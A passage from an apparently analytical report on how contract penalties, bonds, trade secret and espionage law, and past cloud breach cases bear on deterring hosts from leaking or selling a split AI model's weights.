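Posner applied the penalty rule to Carborundum, but he doubted that it made sense for large companies and thought it odd for judges to protect them from their own bargains. A company that accepts a penalty makes its promise more believable, and may win a contract that it would otherwise lose. A new hosting company with little reputation could use a penalty this way. In a later opinion, available on Justia, Posner's court likened an agreed sum to a partial settlement, which courts normally welcome because it leaves less to argue about.

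The best-known economic objection to enforcing penalty clauses is that they prevent useful breaches. In Posner's example, breaking a contract costs the victim $12,000 and earns the party in breach $20,000. If that party pays the victim $12,000 in compensation, the victim is no worse off and the party in breach keeps $8,000. A $25,000 penalty would prevent this breach. Posner answers that competent parties will consider this risk before they agree to the clause.

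The objection is weak for leaked weights because it assumes that the party in breach pays for the harm. A host that expects to pay damages one time in twenty would sell the weights for $2 billion even if the owner lost $20 billion, since its expected damages would be only $1 billion. A buyer that valued the weights more than the owner did could ask for a licence. When most breaches go untraced, ordinary damages are too small to prevent even wasteful breaches, so the economic case for a penalty is stronger here than in *Lake River*.

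Some of the arguments against enforcement are also stronger here. Posner acknowledges that a penalty can bankrupt the company that owes it and hurt its other creditors, but gives this little weight because businesses may take all sorts of risks. A $20 billion claim against a host that had borrowed heavily to build data centres would fall largely on lenders who had no say in the clause. The clause would also give the owner a reason to frame its hosts for a leak, since it would collect $38 billion more than the $2 billion the leak cost it. Paying that surplus to a charity would reduce the temptation but might not satisfy a British court, because the test in *Cavendish* compares the burden on the host with the owner's interest.

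Neuberger and Sumption doubt that judges would invent the penalty rule today. They kept it because nearly every western legal system has one and because legislation doesn't protect small businesses from unfair terms the way it protects consumers. The second reason hardly applies to a cloud company, but the rule applies regardless of a party's wealth.

### Taking or holding the money first

An owner might try to avoid the penalty rule by getting hold of the money before any trial. The usual arrangements differ in how far they achieve this:

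| Arrangement | Does the penalty rule apply? | Can the host get the money back? | What releases the money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forfeitable deposit | Yes | Yes, if a court finds the forfeiture excessive | The proof that the contract requires |
| Standby letter of credit | Not to the bank's promise, but usually to the contract behind it | Yes, by suing the owner | The documents that the letter lists |
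| Surety's performance bond | Yes | It seldom needs to, since the surety pays only the loss | Proof that the host broke the contract |
| Deferred fees | Often not, if they are a genuine part of the price | It has to sue for fees the owner withheld | The condition in the contract |
| Smart contract | Probably, if the owner and host have a contract | Yes in principle, but perhaps not in practice | Evidence that a program can check |

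**A deposit** gives the owner possession of the money but not a right to keep all of it. In a Jamaican land sale that Neuberger and Sumption discuss, the buyer paid a 25% deposit and then defaulted. The court ruled the forfeiture invalid because the customary deposit was 10%, and even that was allowed only as an anomalous exception for land. American courts treat a retained deposit on a sale of goods as liquidated damages, according to the *Sales and Leases Outline*, and would probably treat a hosting deposit the same way. German law may favour the owner, because section 343 allows no reduction of a penalty once the debtor has paid it. However, a host could argue that having its deposit seized isn't the same as paying.

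A standby letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay the owner when the owner presents certain documents. The bank checks the documents but doesn't investigate whether the host leaked anything, and a court will normally stop the payment only for fraud. The owner then holds the money during the dispute, which removes the long delay and much of the risk that the host hides its assets. The owner may still have to return anything above its actual loss. In *Cargill v Bangladesh Sugar* (1998), the English Court of Appeal decided that a buyer who called in a similar guarantee had to do this unless the contract clearly provided otherwise.

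The documents required for payment matter more than the form of the letter of credit. If the owner needs only its own signed statement that the host leaked the weights, it can collect on suspicion, and an honest host would demand a high price for taking that risk. If the letter requires an arbitrator's ruling, the owner must still prove who leaked them. The bank will also want collateral for a promise this large, so a letter of credit ties up much of the same money as a bond.

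**A surety's performance bond** does less for the owner, despite its name. The surety, usually an insurance company, agrees to answer for the host's breach up to a stated limit. It can normally raise the same defences as the host, and a $40 billion limit doesn't entitle the owner to $40 billion for a $2 billion loss. The surety then claims the money back from the host. This protects the owner if the host goes bankrupt, but doesn't make the expected penalty any larger than the loss. (In international trade, "performance bond" can also mean a bank guarantee payable on demand, which works like a letter of credit.)

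### Fees that a host earns by keeping the secret

**Deferred fees** have the best chance of being enforced. Talal El Makdessi founded an advertising group, sold part of it to Cavendish and promised not to compete. The last two instalments of the price depended on his keeping that promise. He broke it and stood to lose up to $44 million, although the group settled its own claim against him for $500,000. The Supreme Court let Cavendish keep the money. Neuberger and Sumption reasoned that the business was worth much less without his loyalty, so the clause adjusted the price rather than punishing the breach.

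An owner could pay a host separately for computing and for secrecy, and hold back the secrecy payment until the model is obsolete. That payment would have to reflect what secrecy is worth to the owner. A clause that let the owner withhold every payment for any small fault would resemble one in the building contract in *Gilbert-Ash v Modern Engineering* (1974), which the judges accepted was a penalty. In *Vivienne Westwood v Conduit Street* (2017), an English court also struck down a term that took away a tenant's rent discount, including for past years, after almost any breach. American courts may also be open to a deferred payment for secrecy. In *Cantor Fitzgerald v Ainslie* (2024), Delaware's Supreme Court let a partnership withhold deferred payments from former partners who had joined competitors, because not competing was a condition of being paid.

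The owner could also offer each host a bonus if the weights have not surfaced by a certain date, regardless of the host's own conduct and without requiring the host to guarantee that outcome. In England the penalty rule covers only payments triggered by a breach, so it wouldn't apply to a bonus the host failed to earn, though a court would check that the bonus was not a disguised penalty. Australian courts could still intervene, because in 2012 they extended the rule beyond breaches of contract.

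The owner can withhold such a bonus if it detects a leak, without identifying who was responsible, and it already has the money. If the owner has a 50% chance of detecting a leak, two hosts that could make $2 billion between them from it would need bonuses of $2 billion each. That is less than two months' fees under a contract the size of Anthropic's with SpaceX. Deferring the bonus would cost each host about $160 million a year at 8%. The bonus has the same weaknesses as charging every host when weights surface, and the owner would save $6 billion if its own copy leaked. It is also useless against a sale that stays secret until after the payment date.

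### Letting a program seize the bond

A smart contract can transfer a bond without the owner going to court, but the host would need a court to get its money back. Neuberger and Sumption say that the penalty rule can cover transfers of assets as well as payments, and that courts look at the substance of a term, whatever the parties call it. Having a program carry out a penalty clause is therefore unlikely to make it lawful.

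In 2021, the Law Commission of England and Wales advised the government that existing contract law could accommodate contracts that run partly or wholly as code. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court applied ordinary contract law to cryptocurrency trades that computer programs had made without human involvement, and held the exchange liable for having reversed them. Neither the advice nor the ruling settles whether slashing is a penalty. A validator on a public blockchain may have no contract with anyone, which makes it harder to say what it has breached or whom it could sue. A host serving an AI developer would have a signed contract with a wealthy company it could sue.

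The host could still have difficulty getting the bond back. If the program sends the money to the owner, a court can order the owner to return the excess. If the program destroys it, as some blockchain protocols do, the host would be asking the owner for billions of dollars it never received. An owner worried about such a claim could have the program move the bond to an escrow account until an arbitrator rules. The arbitrator would have to apply the penalty rule and would want proof of who pooled the shares.

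## What do trade secret and espionage laws add?

A hosting contract binds only the companies that sign it, and courts rarely award more than the owner lost when one of them breaks it. Trade secret law covers anyone who deliberately steals, buys or uses a secret, whether or not they signed a contract. An American court can make them pay up to three times the owner's loss and can send the people involved to prison.

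### Whether weights and shares count as secrets

Under the federal definition of a trade secret, in section 1839(3) of title 18 of the US Code (reproduced by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property), the owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. The information must also have economic value because others who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. The law firm Mayer Brown's *The Rise of Trade Secret Litigation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists trained models among the things that can qualify. Frontier weights should easily meet the value requirement, since competitors would pay to have them.

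Trade secret claims sometimes fail the test of reasonable measures. In *Trinidad v OpenAI* (2026), a woman claimed that OpenAI had taken methods she had developed in conversations with ChatGPT. EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce, reports that the judge dismissed her federal claim because she hadn't alleged any reasonable effort to keep the methods secret. Splitting weights among hosts would be good evidence of such an effort. But the law doesn't demand perfect security, and an owner that gives each host a whole copy under a confidentiality agreement, with strict access controls, probably does enough. Splitting also wouldn't excuse an owner that left its original copy on a poorly guarded machine.

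Splitting weights could eventually raise the standard of protection that courts expect from every developer. In *Trade Secrets 2026*, Gershenson and Pope (2026) imagine an arms race in which companies must keep improving their protection to satisfy the courts. If most developers split their weights, a thief who stole from one that didn't could argue that it had been careless.

A single share is less clearly a trade secret, because it is useless by itself. But the definition covers potential as well as actual value, and a share is valuable to somebody who expects to get another. Prosecutors can avoid the question by charging an attempt or a conspiracy, which carry the same maximum penalties as theft. In *United States v Hsu* (1998), an FBI agent posed as a broker selling the production method for a cancer drug. The appeal court held that prosecutors didn't have to prove the documents on offer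 contained a real secret. An agent could similarly pose as a collector of shares, which makes it risky for a host to deal with a stranger.

Trade secret law also covers hosts that run the model through a joint computation without rebuilding the weights, because misappropriation includes using a secret without consent after acquiring it under a duty to limit its use.

Weights stop being a trade secret once they are widely available. In *DVD Copy Control Association v Bunner* (2004), a California appeal court overturned an order against republishing a program that decrypted DVDs, because the program had probably spread too widely to remain a secret. The people who first leaked a model would still owe damages, since the weights were secret when they took them. But the owner probably could not use trade secret law against people who downloaded the file later.

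### Damages above the owner's loss

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets trade secret owners sue in federal court. Under section 1836(b)(3) of title 18, a court can order the defendant to stop using the secret. It can also award the owner's actual loss plus any of the defendant's gains not already counted in that loss, or charge a reasonable royalty instead. If the defendant acted wilfully and maliciously, the court can add legal fees and exemplary damages of up to twice that award. Contract law's penalty rule doesn't apply to these sums, because Congress set them.

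Suppose a secret sale earns two hosts $2 billion and costs the owner $5 billion. As before, contract damages of $5 billion deter the sale only if the chance of paying is at least 40%. Under the statute the hosts could owe $15 billion, so a 13% chance is enough. If the buyer kept the model to itself and the owner lost nothing, contract damages would be close to zero. The owner could still claim the hosts' $2 billion gain and up to $4 billion in exemplary damages, which would deter the sale at a 33% chance of paying.

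The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 adds criminal penalties. A company's fine can reach three times the value of the secret to that company, including the research costs it avoided. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* reports that GPT-5 cost more than $2 billion to develop. A buyer that avoided spending that much could face a fine of over $6 billion. The two hosts, having made $1 billion each, could face $3 billion each. With the maximum civil award, they would owe $21 billion. That is more than many hosts could pay, but only about half of the $40 billion that Becker's rule requires at a 5% chance of paying.

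| Law | What somebody must show | Maximum penalty | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defend Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. § 1836 | The defendant knew or had reason to know of the theft | Loss and remaining gains, plus twice that sum if wilful and malicious | The owner |
| Economic Espionage Act, § 1832 (theft) | The defendant knew, and intended to benefit someone other than the owner | 10 years in prison; for a company, $5 million or three times the value, whichever is greater | The government |
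| Economic Espionage Act, § 1831 (espionage) | The defendant also knew or intended that a foreign government, or a body or agent it controls, would benefit | 15 years and $5 million; for a company, $10 million or three times the value, whichever is greater | The government |
| EU Trade Secrets Directive | The defendant knew or ought to have known of the theft | Damages that match the harm | The owner |
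| Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, 50 U.S.C. § 1709 | The president determines that a foreign person knowingly took part or benefited | Frozen assets and other sanctions | Nobody |

Individuals convicted of theft under section 1832 can be fined $250,000 or twice the gain or loss, whichever is greater, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage*. Because criminal fines go to the government, they give an owner less reason to frame a host than exemplary damages do.

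The 2016 EU directive defines trade secrets in nearly the same way. Article 14 lets courts consider the thief's profits when setting damages, but the directive doesn't provide for multiplied damages and leaves criminal penalties to each country. Germany's maximum is three years in prison, or five if the thief does it as a business or knows that somebody will use the secret abroad.

A statutory claim can also outlast a bond. An American owner has three years to sue from the day it discovers the theft, or should have discovered it. If the owner learns of a leak six years after a hosting contract ends, it can still sue, even though it will probably have returned the bond by then.

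### What past thefts cost the thieves

Motorola's dispute with Hytera, a Chinese maker of two-way radios, shows how long it can take to collect a large award. Hytera began recruiting Motorola's engineers in 2006 and told them to bring Motorola's secrets, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Telecommunications Company Fined $50 Million for Conspiring To Steal Technology* (2026). Motorola sued in 2017. Motorola Solutions' *History of Case* describes a case involving three engineers who changed employers, more than 10,000 confidential documents and millions of lines of source code. Hytera sold the resulting radios openly, so Motorola could examine them.

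In 2020, a jury awarded Motorola $764 million against Hytera, according to *Hytera ordered to pay $50 million in US trade secret case* (Shao, 2026). The trial court reduced the damages, and the judgment came to $631.6 million with interest and legal fees. In 2024, an appeal court upheld $407.4 million under the Defend Trade Secrets Act and sent the rest back for recalculation. Two thirds of the amount upheld was exemplary damages, the largest share the act allows. By July 2026, Motorola had recovered $232 million on the judgment and $61 million in royalties, according to *Motorola Solutions Recovers $232 Million From Hytera* (The Critical Communications Review, 2026). Most of this came in 2025 and 2026. Discounted at 8% a year, a dollar paid eight years into the lawsuit was worth 54 cents when the suit began.

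Motorola had to keep returning to court to collect from Hytera. Its accounts, reproduced in edgar.tools' *Commitments and Contingencies*, describe rival proceedings in China and an American contempt order in April 2024. The order briefly barred Hytera from selling the disputed radios anywhere in the world. A sales ban is a powerful threat to a company with products on the market, but a weak one to a buyer who runs a stolen model in private.

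The criminal case added less. Hytera pleaded guilty in 2025, and in March 2026 the judge fined it $50 million, although he found that Hytera had cost Motorola $214 million in profits. He ordered no further restitution because of the civil payments. Hytera has until the end of 2029 to pay the fine. Prosecutors had also charged seven employees. One pleaded guilty and agreed to cooperate, and warrants are out for the other six.

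American Superconductor, which makes software that controls wind turbines, recovered a small part of its loss from Sinovel, its largest customer. In 2011, Sinovel bribed an engineer at American Superconductor's Austrian subsidiary to copy the code, and stopped paying the company for its products. American Superconductor's staff noticed a Sinovel turbine running software they had not released. Investigators then found the engineer's emails and chat messages with Sinovel, and copies of the code in turbines in Massachusetts. A jury convicted Sinovel in 2018. The judge put American Superconductor's loss at over $550 million. Sinovel paid $57.5 million to settle the company's claims, and a $1.5 million fine.

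Nobody appears to have tested these laws yet on the theft of a frontier model's weights. The closest criminal case is against Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who took information about the chips and software Google uses to train large models. Prosecutors said he uploaded more than 500 files to a personal Google Cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023, and downloaded the material to his own computer in December 2023. A jury convicted him in January 2026 on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

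In August, Judge Vince Chhabria set aside the espionage convictions. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports a September sentence for the thefts of one day less than 12 months in prison, over $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine. Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) puts the fine at $2,500. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

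Peter Williams, who ran a division of the defence contractor L3Harris, received a much longer sentence, 87 months, for selling eight of its hacking tools to a Russian broker for cryptocurrency. L3Harris lost about $35 million, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months for selling stolen cyber-exploit trade secrets* (2026), and Williams forfeited $1.3 million, a house and other property.

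The threat of prison can deter employees in a way that a bond can't, but its effect still depends on the chance of conviction. If the engineer offered $5 million for a share faces a 5% chance of conviction, the expected prison time is about 18 days with Ding's sentence and about four months with Williams's. Many people would refuse because of the disgrace and the lost career, but a risk-neutral engineer might accept.

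### Whether pooling would leave similar records

In most of these cases, the thief had to move information somewhere it didn't belong. Ding's uploads left records on Google's network, and Sinovel's turbines contained code that the owner could recognise. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files to a personal system and deleted logs to hide it. An employee who steals a share from a host might leave similar evidence.

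Two companies that pool their shares don't need to break into anything, because each is already entitled to hold its own share. The payment may be easier to trace than the copying, because $1 billion is hard to hide in a company's accounts. Prosecutors can obtain search warrants and bank records, and can offer a suspect leniency for testimony, but they first need grounds for suspicion, which they won't get from a sale that nobody has detected.

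An engineer who discovers the pooling could supply those grounds. Section 1833(b) bars the host from suing the engineer under American trade secret law for disclosing its secrets in confidence to an American official or a lawyer, if the sole purpose is to report a suspected crime. It doesn't protect an engineer who takes the evidence straight to the owner.

In extraordinary circumstances, the owner can also ask a court to order federal officers to seize property without warning the person who holds it. The owner must show that this person actually has the stolen secret and would hide or destroy it if warned. It must also describe what the officers should take and post security in case the seizure proves wrongful. An owner that knows which server contains its weights might meet these conditions, but one that wants to search three hosts to find out which two colluded would not.

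Courts are reluctant to hold a defendant liable on probabilities alone. In *Smith v Rapid Transit* (1945), a bus forced a woman's car off the road in Massachusetts, and the defendant ran the only licensed bus line on that street. The state's highest court still refused to let a jury infer that the bus was the defendant's. A model owner could face the same problem under 2-of-3 sharing. If the owner proves that exactly two hosts pooled their shares, and nothing distinguishes the three, each host has a two-thirds chance of being guilty. That seems to meet the civil standard of proof, more likely than not, for all three hosts, even though one must be innocent. If there is instead an even chance that the leak came from the owner's own systems, each host's probability of guilt falls to one third, which wouldn't meet the standard even if a court accepted such figures.

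Altering the weights would make the theft harder to prove. Trade secret law allows reverse engineering and independent invention, so a buyer who has retrained a stolen model could say that it came from distillation. The buyer could also argue that distillation is lawful, since whether it counts as misappropriation is unsettled.

### Foreign buyers and governments

Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions* notes that lawsuits and prosecutions often fall short when the thieves or beneficiaries are abroad. Under section 1837, the American statutes apply to conduct overseas if the offender is an American citizen, permanent resident or company, or if an act in furtherance of the offence takes place in the United States. If an owner chose American companies for two of its three hosts, every pair that could rebuild the weights would include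 at least one company that the law covers wherever it acts.

A foreign government is harder to sue because American law gives states immunity, with exceptions that include commercial activity. In *Broidy v Qatar* (2020), an American businessman accused Qatar of hacking his emails and brought claims that included one under trade secret law. The appeal court held that Qatar was immune because such spying isn't commercial. An owner could argue that buying weights from a host is more like an ordinary purchase, but a government that wanted them for its intelligence service would dispute this. Even if the owner won, it couldn't get punitive damages from the state itself and might find few assets that a court could seize. The immunity wouldn't protect an American host that sold the weights.

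It is also hard to prove that a state was behind a theft. Ding had applied to a Chinese government talent programme and told investors about China's national AI policy. But Judge Chhabria, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), found only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government". Prosecutors usually prove the connection through communications, payments or a documented relationship, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. A state that bought weights through a private company could avoid leaving such evidence.

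Sanctions don't require a trial. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (50 U.S.C. § 1709) requires the president to sanction foreign persons who knowingly take part in or benefit from a significant theft that threatens American security or the economy. The law also covers people who should have known. A foreign company faces at least five of twelve listed penalties, such as frozen assets and bans on loans, unless the president waives them.

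The government first used the act in February 2026, against Operation Zero, the broker that bought Williams's tools, its owner, and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates. The act therefore reaches those who buy and resell secrets stolen by others (King & Spalding, *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets*, 2026). In October, two months after the judge rejected the espionage charges against Ding, the State Department sanctioned his company, Zhisuan, and four entities connected with the Chinese investor MiraclePlus. The sanctions include a ban on Americans buying significant stakes in them or large amounts of their debt (China Money Network, *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets*, 2026).

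Such a ban would hurt a foreign intelligence service much less than a start-up that hoped to attract American investors. The act doesn't apply to American hosts, and it expires in January 2030. Unless Congress renews it, the president couldn't use it against the buyer of a model stolen in 2028 if the theft was discovered in 2031.

### Whether a liability cap limits these claims

Many hosting contracts cap damages under every theory of liability, which appears to include statutory claims. The cap protects only the parties it names, so a thief or an outside buyer couldn't rely on it. It also doesn't limit criminal fines, because those aren't claims by the owner.

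If a host sells its share, courts will probably disregard the contract's liability cap. California's civil code forbids contracts that exempt people from responsibility for wilful injury. In *New England Country Foods v VanLaw* (2025), a company accused its manufacturer of trying to copy its barbecue sauce and sell the copy to its main customer. Their contract excluded lost profits and punitive damages. The state's supreme court held that such limits can't reduce damages for wilful injury, though they still apply to a simple breach of contract. New York courts follow a similar principle. An owner would therefore probably recover more by proving misappropriation than by proving only a breach of contract.

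The contract's liability cap matters most when a host carelessly lets an intruder in, and trade secret law gives the owner little help in that case. A host that failed to update its software has neither used the secret nor intentionally disclosed it, so it probably hasn't misappropriated anything. If the owner could find the intruder, it could sue for up to three times its loss, but any claim against the host would have to be made under the contract, where the cap applies.

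## Who paid after past cloud key and data compromises?

When thieves have taken data from a cloud provider's systems, the provider's customers have usually paid the people harmed, and the provider has paid those customers little or nothing, as far as public records show. These cases are better evidence about carelessness than about collusion, because outsiders carried out all the attacks and none is known to involve hosts conspiring against a customer.

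### The stolen Microsoft key

The closest precedent for a leaked share is the theft of a signing key from Microsoft. Microsoft's login servers give each user a signed digital pass, called a token, and its email servers admit anyone whose token has a valid signature. In May 2023, Storm-0558, a hacking group linked to China, began forging tokens with a key Microsoft created in 2016. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw let it open business and government mailboxes too. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the group got into mailboxes at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary's, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

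The State Department noticed the intrusion on 15 June and told Microsoft the next day. The department's security team had written an alert based on a log of mailbox access, which Microsoft supplied only with a premium licence. Microsoft took ten more days to discover that the intruders were forging tokens with its own key. It then drew up 46 hypotheses about the theft, including that an insider stole the key during its creation. Nine months later, it still didn't know how or when the intruders had obtained the key. It had published a probable explanation in September 2023. In November it admitted to the board that this explanation was inaccurate, but it didn't correct it publicly until March 2024.

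This suggests that it would be hard to find out who leaked a model's weights. Microsoft was searching its own systems and had strong reasons to find the answer. The owner of a model would be investigating three other companies, at least two of which might be hiding something. Microsoft's standard logs went back only 30 days. If the companies holding shares kept logs for a similar time, a share copied a year before the owner became suspicious might leave no record. The intruders also left traces each time they used Microsoft's key, as a thief does when using a stolen bitcoin key, but a buyer of weights would leave no such traces by using them.

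The board, a panel of officials and industry experts, concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. But it had no power to award damages, and no payment from Microsoft to the 22 organisations appears to be public. Microsoft agreed to give more customers the premium log at no extra charge. The Trump administration dismissed the board's members in January 2025, so an owner of model weights can't count on a similar inquiry after a leak.

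### Customers who paid for thefts from the cloud

In March 2019, Paige Thompson, a former AWS engineer, exploited a badly configured firewall to copy data on about 106 million people. The data belonged to Capital One, an American bank that stored it with AWS. Capital One learnt of the theft in July, when a stranger who had seen Thompson's posts about it emailed the bank. The FBI arrested Thompson 12 days later.

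A federal bank regulator fined Capital One $80 million for managing its move to the cloud poorly, and the bank paid $190 million to settle its customers' lawsuit. The customers had also sued Amazon, but Capital One funded the settlement. The bank had up to $400 million of insurance for such incidents, with a $10 million deductible, so insurers may have borne part of the cost. A court sentenced the hacker, Paige Thompson, to time served plus probation. An appeal court overturned that sentence in 2025 as too lenient.

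A larger theft in 2024 involved Snowflake, which stores and analyses data for other companies. At least 165 organisations lost data, according to Bloomberg Law's *Snowflake Loses Two More Bids to Dismiss Data Breach Plaintiffs* (2025). The thefts began around April. In June, Mandiant, a security company that investigated for Snowflake, reported that the thieves had logged in with customers' stolen passwords. The accounts didn't require a second proof of identity.

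Knowing the cause so soon didn't settle who was to blame. The people whose data the thieves took say that Snowflake and its customers shared responsibility for security, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Montana's *Snowflake, Data Security Breach Litigation*. So far the customers have paid:

- AT&T agreed to pay $177 million over two breaches, and a judge approved the settlement in October 2026, according to AARP's *AT&T Customers Could Get $5K in $177M Settlement* (2026). Only $28 million of this concerns the Snowflake theft, as *$177 Million AT&T Settlement Resolves Data Breach Lawsuit Over Two 2024 Cyberattacks* explains. The thieves took call and text records of nearly all AT&T's mobile customers, most of whom can expect $6.50 to $8.10 if they filed a claim.
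- Advance Auto Parts paid $10 million and the retailer Neiman Marcus $3.5 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Advance Auto, Neiman Marcus Settle Snowflake Data Breach Suits* (2025).

All three companies settled claims that they had failed to protect people's data. Lawyers will receive $59 million of AT&T's $177 million settlement, according to Law360's *AT&T Users' Attys Score $59M, $177M Data Breach Deal OK'd*.

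Snowflake's own costs are still unknown. In December 2025, the court permanently dismissed the Advance Auto claimants' case against Snowflake at both sides' request (*Order Granting Joint Motion to Dismiss Claims by Advance Auto Plaintiffs*, 2025). The order doesn't mention a payment. Other consumers and a group of banks are still suing. Snowflake's annual report, filed in March 2026 and reproduced by edgar.tools, describes those cases as in discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, and gives no estimate of the possible loss. Snowflake also promises to cover certain claims that outsiders bring against its customers and partners, but its losses from these promises were not material in any of the last three financial years.

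Discovery can force a company to disclose records it would rather keep private. The judge ordered Ticketmaster, another Snowflake customer, to hand over material about its breach investigation and security spending, and fined it $5,000 for abusing the discovery process, according to Law360's *Ticketmaster Can't Shield Breach Probe In Snowflake MDL*. An owner could use discovery against a host, but only after it had enough evidence to sue. A $5,000 fine wouldn't persuade a host to produce records that could cost it a $20 billion bond, but courts can punish serious concealment much more heavily, even by deciding the case against the party responsible.

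### Delta's attempt to get past a cap

The most direct test of a liability cap comes from an outage rather than a theft. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Delta Air Lines cancelled 7,000 flights. Identifying the cause took hours, and nobody disputes that the update was CrowdStrike's.

Delta put its loss at $500 million (Fortune, 2024). CrowdStrike's lawyer says the contract limits what Delta can still recover to single-digit millions, according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*. If he is right, Delta will recover less than 2% of its loss. To get more, Delta has to show that CrowdStrike's conduct was worse than an ordinary mistake, because courts in Georgia, where Delta sued, follow much the same rule on gross negligence as those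 in New York.

In May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed Delta to try to prove that CrowdStrike was grossly negligent, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). Delta says CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on a single computer. The judge also cited a public admission by CrowdStrike's president that the company had done something "horribly wrong", quoted in AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage*. She also let Delta pursue a computer trespass claim over an alleged unauthorised way into Delta's systems.

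The ruling shows that a claim of gross negligence can survive the first stage of a lawsuit, but not that it can defeat a liability cap. At that stage, the judge must assume Delta's allegations are true. The two sides were still exchanging evidence when CrowdStrike (2026) reported to investors in June, almost two years after the outage.

A liability cap may leave a provider with too little reason to take care, even if there is a fair chance that a court will set it aside. Suppose an outage costs a customer $500 million, and the provider owes $10 million under the cap or the full $500 million if a court finds gross negligence. A testing system that costs $5 million a year would cut the annual chance of an outage from 3% to 1%. This would save the customer an average of $10 million a year, so the system is worth buying. But if courts find gross negligence in one case out of four, the provider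 expects to pay about $133 million per outage, and the testing saves it only $2.7 million a year. The provider would have to expect such a finding in about half of all cases before the system paid for itself. The same arithmetic applies to a host deciding how carefully to guard its share.

Other claims against CrowdStrike have been less successful. A federal court dismissed a lawsuit by airline passengers, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in May 2026. CrowdStrike reports that it has offered settlements to some customers, but that the amounts are immaterial and fully covered by its insurance. It also gave customers what it calls commitment packages, largely extra software and longer subscriptions. These cost CrowdStrike some revenue but kept customers using its products.

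### Who paid in each case

The table compares these four cases with three others, RSA, DigiNotar and Blackbaud, in which the provider suffered more. RSA made tokens, small devices that display login codes. DigiNotar issued certificates that prove a website is genuine, and Blackbaud sells cloud software to charities and schools.

| Case | What was lost | How the cause emerged | Who paid | Legal basis |
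|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, 2011 | Secret keys used to generate login codes | RSA detected the attack and announced it in March | RSA's parent company, EMC, took a $66 million charge, largely to replace tokens and monitor customers | None; it acted voluntarily |
| DigiNotar, 2011 | Control of its certificate system | Staff noticed in July; the public learnt in late August | DigiNotar's owner and creditors lost money when it went bankrupt | Bankruptcy law |
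| Capital One on AWS, 2019 | Data on about 106 million people | A stranger's email after four months | Capital One: $80 million to the government and $190 million to customers | Banking rules; settlement of a consumer lawsuit |
| Blackbaud, 2020 | Data held for over 13,000 organisations | Staff noticed after three months | Blackbaud: $49.5 million to American states and $3 million to the securities regulator | Consumer protection, breach notification and securities laws |
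| Microsoft, 2023 | A signing key and government emails | The State Department noticed within weeks; the cause of the key theft was still unknown in March 2024 | No known payment to the victims | None |
| Snowflake, 2024 | Data from at least 165 organisations | Investigators traced stolen passwords in about two months | AT&T, Advance Auto and Neiman Marcus: $41.5 million in total; Snowflake's payments unknown | Settlements of consumer lawsuits |
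| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Use of Windows computers | Hours | Customers bore most losses; CrowdStrike's insurers cover small settlements | Contract and negligence claims, with Delta's still undecided |

No provider in the seven cases is known to have paid large damages to a business customer. The money went mainly to governments and to individuals, who never signed the provider's contract and so aren't bound by its liability cap. Individuals can also sue together, as millions did over the AT&T breaches.

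An owner of leaked weights would be in a weaker position than those individuals. Weights aren't personal data, so a leak wouldn't set off the lawsuits and fines that follow when a company loses names and social security numbers. The owner would have to sue under its contract, as Delta is doing. People harmed by misuse of the model might sue a host for negligence, as the consumers and banks are suing Snowflake, but they would have to show that the copy used to harm them came from the leak.

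Providers usually pay little, and RSA and Blackbaud are the clearest exceptions. RSA replaced tokens because customers would otherwise have stopped trusting them. This worked because a new token contains a new secret, but a host can't undo a leak of weights by replacing its share. Blackbaud paid governments, partly because it had misled people about the attack. It first said the attacker had not taken bank details or social security numbers, and was slow to correct this after staff learnt otherwise.

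United Airlines might be another exception. According to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*, the airline's insurer is refusing to pay for the 2024 outage, arguing that third parties have already compensated United in full. If CrowdStrike was one of them, at least one large customer has done much better than Delta. But the insurer has an interest in making this argument, and CrowdStrike has described its settlement offers as immaterial, which suggests that it hasn't paid any customer hundreds of millions of dollars.

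These cases came to light because computers crashed, a thief boasted, or somebody noticed intruders. The table can't include thefts that nobody noticed, so an owner can't use it to estimate how often leaks go undetected. The cases also don't show how courts would treat two hosts that sold a customer's weights.

### Whether reputation punishes providers instead

A provider that pays no damages may still lose customers. Economists often estimate this loss with an event study, which compares a company's share price after some news with the price expected from movements in the rest of the market. If a company's shares normally move with the market but fall by 1% on the day of a breach while the market rises by 1%, economists attribute a 2% loss to the breach.

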